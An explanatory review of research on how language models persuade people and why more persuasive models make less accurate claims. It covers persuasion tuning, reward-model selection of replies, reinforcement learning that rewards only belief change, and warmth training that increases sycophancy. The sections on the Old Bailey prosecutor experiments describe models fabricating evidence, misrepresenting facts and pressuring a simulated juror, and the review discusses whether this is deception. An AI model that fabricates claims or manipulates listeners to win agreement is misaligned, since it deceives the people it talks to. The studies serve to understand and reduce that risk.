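# The persuasion–accuracy tradeoff across language models and capability levels

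## What is measured when a language model persuades

In experiments where a language model tries to shift people's opinions, changes that make the model more persuasive tend to make its factual claims less accurate. This pattern is called the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers and governments are interested in persuasion by chatbots because one system can hold a separate conversation with each of millions of voters. Models differ a good deal in how accurate their claims are, and some newer and larger commercial models have made more inaccurate claims than earlier ones.

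### The standard experiment

Much of the evidence comes from one very large study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). The team, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that tests AI systems) and universities in Britain and the United States, ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025. UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this counts people again each time they took part, and the number of distinct people was 42,357.

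Each participant passed a short writing test and was then randomly assigned an issue. Each issue was a policy position, such as that the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Participants rated, on three scales from 0 to 100, whether they supported the position, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences. They also explained their view in their own words.

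Participants were then randomly assigned to conditions. Most talked to a model that the researchers had instructed to persuade them to support the policy without revealing that goal. If a participant already agreed with the policy, the model was to strengthen their agreement. Conversations had to last between two and ten turns, with each turn consisting of one message from each side. Pay did not depend on continuing past the second turn, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

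The researchers also gave the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade, chosen at random. One told it to tell stories, another to listen before arguing, and another to appeal to the person's moral values. The most important one here is the information prompt, which told the model to persuade mainly by presenting facts and evidence. A basic version named no strategy and asked the model to be as persuasive as it could.

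The control group also talked to a model, but about a nonpolitical topic such as dogs, office work or iPhones. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again.

The control group accounts for changes that occur when people answer the same question twice. They may have had time to think, may have just written out their reasons, or may have clicked carelessly the first time. Control participants go through all of this without the persuasion. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement after the conversation between the people a model tried to persuade and the control group, in percentage points on the 0–100 scale. It averaged 9.4 points across all the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

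The measure is paid volunteers' opinions minutes after a conversation with a language model. One month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. The sample was not representative of the UK population, although weighting it by age, sex and education barely changed the main results. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how many people would complete such a conversation unpaid.

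Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used much the same procedure to compare newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human persuaders. The study had the same limit of two to ten turns, a neutral chat for the control group and the same 0–100 ratings, so the unit is the same in both studies. The averages are not directly comparable, because the 2026 study used only ten issues, which competitive debaters had picked as the ones they could argue best, and gave every AI persuader an information-based instruction.

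### One invented conversation

Suppose a participant called Ruth is asked whether the UK should make local buses free, and rates her agreement at 40 out of 100. Over three replies, the model tells her that Luxembourg abolished public transport fares in 2020, that Tallinn made its buses and trams free for residents in 2013, that British bus fares have risen faster than the cost of driving, and that car traffic in Tallinn halved within a year. It also tells her that free buses would make towns friendlier and that buses carry passengers. Ruth then rates her agreement at 52.

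A fact-checkable claim is a statement in the model's message that someone can check against evidence. Ruth received four. That count leaves out the statement that free buses would make towns friendlier, which is closer to an opinion, and the one about passengers, because the researchers excluded statements that obvious. Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation, so Ruth's had a density of 4. The average in the 2025 study was 5.6.

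Now suppose a fact-checker scores the four claims 95, 90, 70 and 5 for accuracy, where 100 is completely accurate. In the study, a version of GPT-4o with web search did the scoring, and human fact-checkers scored a sample for comparison. Claim accuracy is the share of claims that score above 50, here three out of four, or 75%. The average score is 65. Unlike the average, claim accuracy counts a 70 the same as a 95. Hackenburg and colleagues reported both measures and reached substantively the same conclusions with either.

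Claim accuracy is also a share, so it doesn't measure how many claims a persuader makes. A persuader that makes 20 claims at 70% accuracy gives Ruth 14 accurate claims and 6 inaccurate ones. The persuader in the example had a higher accuracy, 75%, but gave her only 3 accurate claims and 1 inaccurate one.

If everyone who talked to this model ended at an average of 61, and the control group at 52, the persuasive effect is 9 points. Ruth's own rise of 12 points is not a persuasive effect, because some of it may have come from thinking about buses for ten minutes.

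### Pre-training, scale and post-training

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Llama 3 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters and was pre-trained on about 15 trillion tokens. After pre-training, a model has absorbed a lot of factual material, but it continues text and does not yet behave like a chatbot.

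Model scale is the size of a model, and Hackenburg and colleagues measured it by the computation that went into pre-training, in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOPs). For all but one of the open models in their table the figure follows a simple rule:

scale ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion parameters and was trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, which works out to 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Llama 3 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵, roughly 5,000 times as much. Because the range is so wide, researchers compare models by factors of ten. The figures for commercial models are outside estimates. The one for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model in the study, is based on industry insiders' remarks that it took about ten times the computation of GPT-4. For GPT-4o, the main table gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, while a table in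 the supplement gives about four times that. This uncertainty also affects any claim about the effect of size among commercial models.

Post-training is all later training that shapes how the model behaves, including how it answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Developers disclose little about it, so Hackenburg and colleagues used two sorts of model. They gave ten open models from the Qwen and Llama families the same further training on 100,000 example conversations. These are the uniformly chat-tuned models, and they differ only in the underlying model. The rest, including GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, are developer post-trained models, which the researchers used as released.

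"Newer", "larger" and "more capable" mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. Newer refers to release date, and larger refers to pre-training computation. More capable means better at some set of tasks, such as mathematics or programming. Both stages of training can improve capability, so a recent small model may outperform an old large one. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o is about a month newer than GPT-4.5, but by the main table's estimates it took less than a fifth of the computation. Hackenburg and colleagues ranked their models by scale, not by scores on capability tests, so the claim that "more capable models were less accurate" goes beyond what they measured.

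### The puzzle, and three kinds of comparison

Overall, the models did reasonably well, with 81% of the 466,769 claims scoring above 50, but accuracy varied widely. In the second experiment, GPT-4.5 had a claim accuracy of 69.7%, against 82.7% for GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older and took perhaps one eightieth of the computation to train. In the third experiment, which began a week after the second ended, GPT-4.5 scored 81.0%, so it is harder to say how inaccurate the model is.

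The study makes three kinds of comparison, which support different conclusions. In all three, the study assigned participants to persuaders at random, so a difference in outcomes comes from the persuaders rather than from differences between the groups of participants. Random assignment does not show which property of the persuaders caused the difference, so the study's findings about accuracy do not necessarily explain the gap.

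When the model stays fixed and the prompt is assigned at random, a difference between prompts is an effect of the prompt. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a claim accuracy of 62% with the information prompt, against 78% with the other prompts, and it was also more persuasive with the information prompt. The prompt caused both changes, but this does not show that the inaccurate claims made the model more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a plain-language summary of the study, gives the same caution and offers another explanation, that a model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones.

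A smaller problem with the accuracy figures is that the averages leave out conversations with no fact-checkable claims. Judging by the sample sizes behind the supplement's tables, about a third of the conversations that GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o held under other prompts in the second experiment contained no such claim, while nearly all of those under the information prompt contained at least one. The averages for the information prompt and the other prompts therefore cover somewhat different sets of conversations, and part of the fall in accuracy could come from that difference.

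How much we can learn from comparing versions of one model with different post-training depends on who did the training. Hackenburg and colleagues made several versions of two Llama models, some with persuasion tuning (post-training or response selection meant to make a model more persuasive) and some without. Because they know exactly what they changed, they can attribute a difference between versions to that procedure.

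The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o are a weaker case. Outsiders believe they are the same size, and the newer one was more persuasive and less accurate. If the underlying model is the same, something in OpenAI's later training produced the difference. The experiment does not show what that was or whether it was one change or many, which is frustrating for a government that wants to know what a developer should do differently.

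GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.5 differ in size, training text, age and post-training all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that scale and post-training may vary together among models post-trained by their developers, which would make the two effects impossible to separate. To address this, they also compared models that were all chat-tuned in the same way. Among these, a tenfold increase in scale went with about 1.8 points more persuasive effect, and larger models were also more accurate. This is much better evidence about size, but it is still a correlation across ten models from two developers. The two model families, Llama and Qwen, were trained on different text, and size was not randomly assigned.

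If the automated fact-checker treated both models' claims alike, the 13-point gap means that people who talked to GPT-4.5 in that experiment received a larger share of inaccurate claims than people who talked to GPT-3.5. But a comparison of two different models doesn't show whether size contributed to the gap, and the results for the chat-tuned models suggest that greater size alone would have increased accuracy.

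## What training a model to persuade does to its accuracy

Persuasion tuning may make a model's claims less accurate, and researchers can test this by applying the tuning themselves. In their second experiment, in March and April 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues applied two kinds, supervised fine-tuning and reward-model selection, to Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters) and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. They randomly assigned participants to talk to a version with one of these, both or neither.

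### How the two methods work

For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers picked 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from their first experiment and trained the Llama models to predict the persuader's replies. Persuasiveness affects training only through the choice of examples. The procedure doesn't test whether the model's own replies would convince anyone or whether their claims are true.

Reward-model selection chooses among the persuader's replies during the conversation, without changing the persuader's parameters. The researchers trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuader writes at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the participant receives only the one the reward model scores highest.

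Suppose that Ruth, the invented participant from the bus conversation, has just written that free buses sound expensive. Three of the twelve candidates might look like this:

| Candidate reply | Claims | Accurate claims | Predicted change in Ruth's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which routes she uses | 0 | – | +2 |
| Mentions that Luxembourg abolished fares in 2020 | 1 | 1 | +5 |
| Mentions Luxembourg, Tallinn and British fares, and adds a false figure for Tallinn's traffic | 4 | 3 | +8 |

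Ruth gets the third reply. The selector scores replies only on predicted change, so the false figure doesn't lower that reply's score. If a fourth candidate made the same argument with the correct figure and scored +7.9, Ruth would still get the third reply.

Selection chooses among replies the persuader would have written anyway, so it can lower accuracy only if the replies that score highest for persuasion also tend to be less accurate. In the example they are, because the reply with the most claims has the most chances to include a false one.

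### What happened to the two Llama models

The table gives the change that each method caused, averaged over the two models. Without persuasion tuning, their average persuasive effect was 7.3 points.

| Method | Persuasive effect | Claim accuracy | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model selection | +2.32 | −2.22 | +1.15 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 | +0.42 |

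Selection lowered accuracy by about one point for each point of persuasion it added. Fine-tuning had no measurable effect on persuasion and made the models considerably more accurate. The 95% intervals for the change in accuracy were −3.1 to −1.3 points for selection and +4.0 to +5.8 points for fine-tuning.

The two methods did not interfere with each other's effect on persuasion. If their effects on accuracy also add up, as the researchers' regression assumed, a Llama model with both would be about 2.6 points more persuasive and 2.7 points more accurate than one with neither. The experiment therefore suggests that a developer who wants a more persuasive model can use other training to recover the accuracy lost to selection, and perhaps to gain more than was lost. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that post-training techniques that increased persuasiveness also systematically decreased accuracy,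 which is true of selection taken alone.

### Why imitation raised accuracy

This result may be surprising, because a small model that copies a larger one's fact-heavy style has to produce as many facts from less knowledge, and could easily invent some of them.

The most likely explanation is that the Llama models learned from a more accurate persuader. All chats in the second round of the first experiment used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so much of the text the Llama models copied probably came from it. In the second experiment, 82% of that version's claims were accurate under ordinary prompts and 73% under the information prompt, compared with around 70% for Llama 3.1 8B without persuasion tuning. Copying GPT-4o may have taught the Llama models which kinds of claims to make, such as well-known facts rather than precise but doubtful statistics.

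Another possible explanation is that any extra training on political conversations would have helped, whoever wrote them. The Llama models' chat training used general conversations, so the persuasive examples may have been their first concentrated practice at arguing about policy. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no version of the models learned from randomly chosen conversations or from a less accurate persuader.

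The difference matters for using imitation as a safeguard. If the Llama models' accuracy came from the teacher, imitating the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive and less accurate, could have lowered their accuracy instead.

### The same tuning on other models

Selection helped the smaller Llama model more. These are the persuasive effects of each version:

| Model | No persuasion tuning | Fine-tuning | Selection | Both |
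|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

The small model gained 3.0 points from selection and the large one 2.1, which halved the gap between them. Each figure in the table has a margin of error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so the difference in gains could well be due to chance. It is clearer that selection brought the small model, which is small enough to run on a laptop, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (8.5 in the same experiment).

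The −2.22 and +4.89 for accuracy are averages over the two models, so they don't show whether the small model lost more accuracy along with its larger gain in persuasion. Comparing the two models' accuracy changes would be the most direct test of whether the tradeoff is worse for weaker models.

Selection increased persuasion much less in commercial models. In the second experiment, the average change for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 was −0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the third, the average change for GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and two versions of GPT-4o was +0.80 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial post-training makes a model's replies more alike, which leaves the selector less variety to choose from.

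Some arithmetic supports this. If the candidates' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Extra candidates therefore add little, and the gain depends mostly on how widely the scores vary. The third experiment used 20 candidates and still produced only about a third of the gain seen in the Llama models. Poor predictions by the reward model could also explain the smaller gain, but that explanation fits less well. The reward model was trained largely on conversations with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and that version gained almost nothing from selection in either experiment.

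Accuracy also changed little, by −1.2 points in the second experiment and −0.3 in the third, and neither change was statistically significant. These results don't rule out a tradeoff in commercial models. If accuracy fell at the same rate as in the Llama models, a 0.8-point gain in persuasion would come with a loss of about 0.8 points of accuracy, which is within the third experiment's 95% interval of −1.1 to +0.5.

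Hackenburg and colleagues also think that selection could increase persuasion more than it did in their study. Their selector compared replies written under one prompt, and a selector that could choose between prompts would have more varied replies to pick from. I expect this would reduce accuracy, because the selector would probably choose replies written under the information prompt most often, and those were the least accurate.

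### Fine-tuning that did increase persuasion

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) got a different result from fine-tuning in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They trained one model, also a version of Llama 3.1 8B, in three stages and tested it after each one.

The researchers began with a copy of the model from which someone had already removed most of the tendency to refuse requests. It still refused an instruction to make text more persuasive, so in the first stage they trained it on conspiracy websites, which removed the remaining refusals. The second stage was supervised fine-tuning on claims paired with persuasive arguments, which Anthropic had published. The third was preference optimization, which uses pairs of arguments for the same claim and trains the model to make the one that moved readers more more probable relative to the other.

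The researchers then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, randomly assigning each participant to texts from one of the three versions, from GPT-4 or from a neutral source. The average change in attitude, on the study's scale, was 0.103 after the conspiracy stage, 0.178 after persuasive fine-tuning and 0.185 after preference optimization. The first increase is statistically significant but modest (0.30 standard deviations), and the second is indistinguishable from zero. Dalmiere and colleagues point out that the preference pairs came from the same data as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

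Fine-tuning on persuasive text raised persuasion by nearly three quarters here and by almost nothing in the 2025 experiment. The starting points probably explain much of the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned models that could already discuss politics sensibly, while Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned one that had just been trained to write like a conspiracy website. The second stage of training may have improved that model's poor writing without making it more persuasive than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Dalmiere and colleagues didn't test this, because they had no group that read the ordinary model's texts.

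Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts moved people no more than the neutral ones did, although participants in the third experiment of the 2025 study who only read a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved by 6.9 points. The study was also not preregistered, and it did not measure accuracy, so it can't show whether the gain came with more false claims. It does show that the same kind of tuning can affect persuasion quite differently depending on the model's state beforehand, so I doubt that a given gain in persuasion will come with the same loss of accuracy in every model.

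### Reinforcement learning that rewards only a change of belief

Selection is a mild form of pressure because it doesn't change the persuader. Reinforcement learning is stronger. Each of the model's outputs receives a score, called the reward, and training changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Over many rounds, this can produce arguments that the original model would almost never have written.

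In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and Princeton University, rewarded a model for changing the listener's mind but not for honesty. They point out that developers now train models for tasks that require persuasion, such as negotiating and running a company, even when they don't set out to train a model to persuade.

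The cases come from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. The persuader plays the prosecutor and has a numbered list of the evidence in the case. A second model plays the juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor sends three messages, and after each one the juror reports a probability that the defendant is guilty. The persuaders were mainly Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, small open models from Alibaba, and the juror was a larger Alibaba model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The researchers trained on 1,121 cases, kept 100 for testing, and used no human participants.

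The reward for each game was:

reward = final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score rewarded the model only for laying out its answer correctly. A neutral juror began at a belief of 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. In each of the 100 training steps, the model argued a case several times, and the algorithm increased the probability of the attempts that scored above the group's average.

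The researchers measure inaccuracy as the number of fabrications per game, not as a share of all claims, so it differs from claim accuracy. A fabrication is a claim about the evidence that the fixed list does not support. The list is the design's main advantage because an auditor can check claims against it without searching the web. The auditor was the same Qwen model that played the juror. It also looked for 11 tactics that the researchers class as misaligned. Some distort the facts, such as misrepresenting a real piece of evidence, and others put pressure on the listener.

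Training made the models much more persuasive. Qwen3-4B raised the stubborn juror's belief in guilt by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 points afterwards, from 10% to 96%. For Qwen3-8B, the increase grew from 37 points to 86. Fabrications also rose, from about one per game to more than six, even though the basic prompt told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They were more common when the juror was harder to convince. Qwen3-4B fabricated evidence in 73% of games after training against the neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against the stubborn one.

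The trained models also fabricated more in other tasks. The researchers tested them, without further training, as an estate agent persuading a buyer to view a house and as a nutritionist advising a patient. For Qwen3-8B, the number of fabrications more than doubled.

To check whether honest argument was too weak to earn much reward, Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games and calculated how strongly each of 42 tactics was associated with a larger change in belief, controlling for the strength of the case, the prompt and the model. False information, misrepresentation and telling the juror what to believe were among the tactics most strongly associated with success, but so were some they class as legitimate, including plain logical argument. Honest tactics could therefore earn a high reward, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones.

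### Deception or hallucination

The researchers call a fabricated claim deception if the model can recognise that the evidence doesn't support it but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model fails to recognise that it is unsupported. Better knowledge might fix hallucination but wouldn't reduce deception.

To separate deception from hallucination, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages (before training, halfway through and at the end) and asked the models at each stage whether the claims were true. In one version of the question, the model saw the case and the evidence list outside any argument. In the other, it saw the trial up to the moment before the fabrication, and the judge interrupted to demand a truthful answer for the record. A fabrication counted as deception if the model called the claim false and as hallucination if it called the claim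 true.

Any given version of the model recognised fabrications from later in training more easily, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But later versions were worse at recognising the same fabrications, and all versions did worse in the middle of a trial than outside it. Wei and colleagues conclude that some fabrication is not deliberate deception.

I think this evidence is weaker than it looks. The test contained only fabricated claims, so a model that had become more likely to answer "true" would give the same results as one that had lost the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A model that is still playing the prosecutor may also defend its own side's claims when the judge asks, even if it would answer differently elsewhere. That would be closer to deception, though the test counts it as hallucination.

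A second experiment also suggests that the misaligned tactics were not mainly caused by a failure to recognise false claims. The researchers gave the models additional training in recognising fabricated evidence, and the models became almost perfect at it, but the number of misaligned tactics per game stayed nearly the same.

### What reduced the fabrication

Before reinforcement learning began, giving the prosecutor a list of permitted and forbidden tactics reduced its use of misaligned tactics by 6% for Qwen3-4B and 14% for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on honest example games reduced it further. Once training rewarded only belief change, however, the models quickly went back to the forbidden tactics. Imitation can make a model's claims more accurate, as in the Llama result above, but later training for persuasion can undo much of the improvement.

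Changing the reward had a larger effect. The researchers subtracted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned tactic used in a game, a penalty equal to the reward for 30 percentage points of belief. After 200 steps, the number of misaligned tactics had fallen by a little over half for both models. Most of the drop was in tactics that pressure the listener. The distorting tactics, which matter most for accuracy, were harder to remove.

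Training improved persuasion less when it included the penalty. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% for Qwen3-4B and 26% for Qwen3-8B, compared with about 75% and 130% without the penalty. The comparison is rough because the penalised models started with the longer prompt.

The two models also responded differently to the same training. Before reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on honest games written by GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, cut misaligned tactics by 45% in Qwen3-4B but only 16% in Qwen3-8B. With the penalty added, though, Qwen3-8B gained more in persuasion (49%, against 31% for Qwen3-4B). Wei and colleagues report that this combination brought both models to a balance of persuasion and honesty comparable to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. They have not tested much larger models.

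### What a simulated listener can show

Simulated listeners make it practical to run thousands of games and see what a reward encourages. For that purpose, the Old Bailey result is convincing. If listeners can't check a claim and the reward depends only on whether they believe it, training doesn't discourage false claims, whoever the listeners are.

The simulated juror is much weaker evidence about how far people would move, or what would move them. It shifted by 37 to 49 points on a 100-point scale before any training for persuasion, while the untuned Llama models moved people by 6 to 8 points on political issues. Part of that gap comes from the subject, since nobody has settled views on a forgotten trial. But the juror was also instructed to update its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, and to report a number after every message.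 The phrase "I urge you to update your belief" became more common in training. It is an odd thing to say to a person, and may work mainly on a language model following such instructions.

Predictions of what will persuade people can also fail when tested on real people. The reward model in the 2025 study was a kind of simulated listener, although it was trained on real people's reactions. Choosing the replies it scored highest made the Llama models more persuasive, but made no difference for commercial models in the second experiment. The researchers found this by testing the selected replies on new participants.

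Nobody has yet done the same for the prosecutors. An experiment could show people the arguments from before and after training, perhaps letting them check the evidence list, and measure how much each set shifts their views. If the fabricated evidence persuaded people no more than the honest version did, we would learn about the training setup from the sixfold rise, but very little about human persuasion.

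## What developers' general training might explain

In the third experiment of the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its claims were 12.5 points less accurate. OpenAI has not disclosed any persuasion tuning of GPT-4o. If the two versions are the same size, as outsiders believe, the cause is probably OpenAI's general chatbot training, but the company publishes too little about that training to confirm this.

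Five explanations are plausible, and more than one could be right. People who rate a model's answers may reward confident, fact-filled ones. Tests may reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Training for a warm or agreeable manner may weaken accuracy. A model that follows instructions better may be more literal in following an instruction to use facts. Some models may simply know more, or have had more training in factual accuracy.

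These explanations predict different results for information density, accuracy at equal density, and accuracy outside persuasion, such as on factual questions. Accuracy at equal density compares two models when they make the same number of claims, which separates the effect of making more claims from the effect of being less careful with each one. Hackenburg and colleagues measured density, but they did not hold the number of claims fixed or test the models outside persuasion, so evidence on the other two measurements has to come from elsewhere.

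### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in general terms how the company post-trains GPT-4o. OpenAI first fine-tunes the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning with several rewards, including for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI doesn't publish the weight of each reward. It released five major updates in the model's first year, each combining many small changes that staff had first tested separately.

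OpenAI announced at least three updates between the two versions in the persuasion study. In the ChatGPT release notes, it described the November 2024 update as making the model's writing more natural and "audience-aware". The January 2025 update moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. The March 2025 update improved instruction-following and made replies slightly more concise, and early testers thought the model better understood what they left unsaid. The notes on that update do not mention factual accuracy in conversation.

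The January change matters because Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as differing only in post-training, which isn't quite true if OpenAI continued pre-training on the newer text. The two versions may also have had different purposes. ChatGPT's users were talking to the March version, while the August version has the date of a model that OpenAI released for developers six days before it updated ChatGPT.

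OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4.5. According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), the company combined new supervision techniques with fine-tuning and human feedback "similar to those used for GPT-4o", and trained the model partly on data from smaller models. The document also lists "safety training for political persuasion tasks" among the precautions but does not describe it. That training could have affected how the model argued in the experiments, in either direction.

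### Rewards from human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard part of post-training, people compare a model's answers. A reward model learns to predict their preferences and then scores the model's answers during reinforcement learning. Raters rarely have time to check every figure in a long answer, so they may prefer an answer with ten precise figures to one with three figures and an admission of doubt, even if four of the ten are wrong.

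*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes the problem to raters' preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, which the reward model learns. The idea is older than the persuasion study. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces it to 2022 work on human feedback by Bai and colleagues, and to the finding that raters prefer answers that agree with them.

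Like reward-model selection, this process doesn't check whether claims are true. If approval is the cause, newer models should make more claims, and those claims should be less accurate even in answers with the same density of claims, because a false figure gets as much approval as a true one. In tasks other than persuasion, errors should increase mainly in long answers, which are the hardest to check.

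People did like these models. Testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o in 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type of query, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025). On the day it was released, the March version of GPT-4o took second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2025). But the models may have been popular for reasons other than dense or confident claims.

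This kind of pressure also existed before 2025. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT in August 2024, it told users that people "tend to prefer" the new model and that it could not yet describe exactly how the answers differed. If approval explains the later fall in accuracy, the pressure must have grown or acted on different qualities after that date. OpenAI has published nothing that would show whether it did.

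There is also evidence that human feedback makes models more accurate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which training on human preferences reduced errors such as repeating conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This may not carry over to persuasion, because most raters can recognise a well-known conspiracy theory but few will know whether a specific statistic is right, such as a claim that traffic in Tallinn halved.

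The size of the gain in persuasion suggests that the March version did more than make additional claims. Across the prompts in the 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasive effect. At that rate, a gain of 3.5 points would take nearly 12 additional claims per conversation. The March version averaged more than 25 claims under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others, so if all eight prompts were equally common, its overall average was probably not much above 12. For additional claims to explain the whole gain, the August version would have had to make almost none. Approval training could account for the rest of the gain, since raters also reward clarity and tone, but so could several of the other explanations.

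### Tests that reward a guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offer a different explanation of why models confidently state falsehoods. They call any such falsehood a hallucination, whether or not the model could have recognised it as false. Their argument has one part for each stage of training.

Pre-training leads to some errors even if the training text contains none. The proof compares two tasks: producing a valid statement, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Producing is at least as hard, because a model that could produce only valid statements could also do the sorting. The researchers derive a lower limit on errors:

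share of generated statements that are errors ≳ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly

The limit is approximate and works best where false alternatives far outnumber true ones, as with birthdays, which have one right date and 364 wrong ones. Some facts also follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model straight out of pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

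Post-training could teach a model to decline such questions, but the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so a model does better on average by guessing whenever it has any chance of being right. With a 10% chance, for example, it expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from declining. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise its expected score only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) made the same argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*.

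Persuasion calls for facts that rarely appear in training text, such as what one council's free bus scheme cost in its second year. A model that tends to guess would supply the figure when it should leave it out. If this explanation is right, such a model should make more claims than one that guesses less and, once it has used up the facts it knows well, be less accurate at the same density of claims. It should also answer more questions wrongly, and decline fewer, on factual tests.

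The factual tests support part of this. On SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.5 answered 62.5% correctly and 37.1% wrongly, while GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and 61.8% wrongly. If these are shares of all the questions, GPT-4.5 declined 0.4% and GPT-4o declined none. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 answered 78% correctly and 19% wrongly, while GPT-4o answered 28% correctly and 52% wrongly. If these are also shares of all the questions, GPT-4.5 left 3% unanswered and GPT-4o left 20%. GPT-4.5 had more knowledge, but on PersonQA it was also more likely to answer.

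A similar pattern has appeared outside persuasion. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company's reasoning model o3 makes more claims than earlier models, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. OpenAI said it did not yet understand why.

This explanation's main weakness is that nearly every developer uses the same tests, so it explains why all models make things up better than why some do so more than others. It can explain those differences only if some developers, or some updates, pushed harder towards guessing. More recent figures suggest that models do differ in this way. The blog Live in the Future lists hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. These rates are probably the share of wrong answers among the questions that a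 model failed to answer correctly. GPT-5.5 has a listed accuracy of 57%, so it can't have got 86% of all questions wrong. If this reading is right, GPT-5.5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 declined most of them. The figures are second-hand, though, and the blog divides percentages of different totals to get about 1.5 false answers for every correct one.

### Warmth and agreement

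Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, ran the best-controlled test of any of these explanations. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. One was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues also tested.

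The researchers then asked each original model and its warm copy questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm copies' error rates were 7.4 points higher on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. Agreeing with users when they are wrong is known as sycophancy.

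Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold copies' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm copies also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a developer who relied on such tests would have missed the problem.

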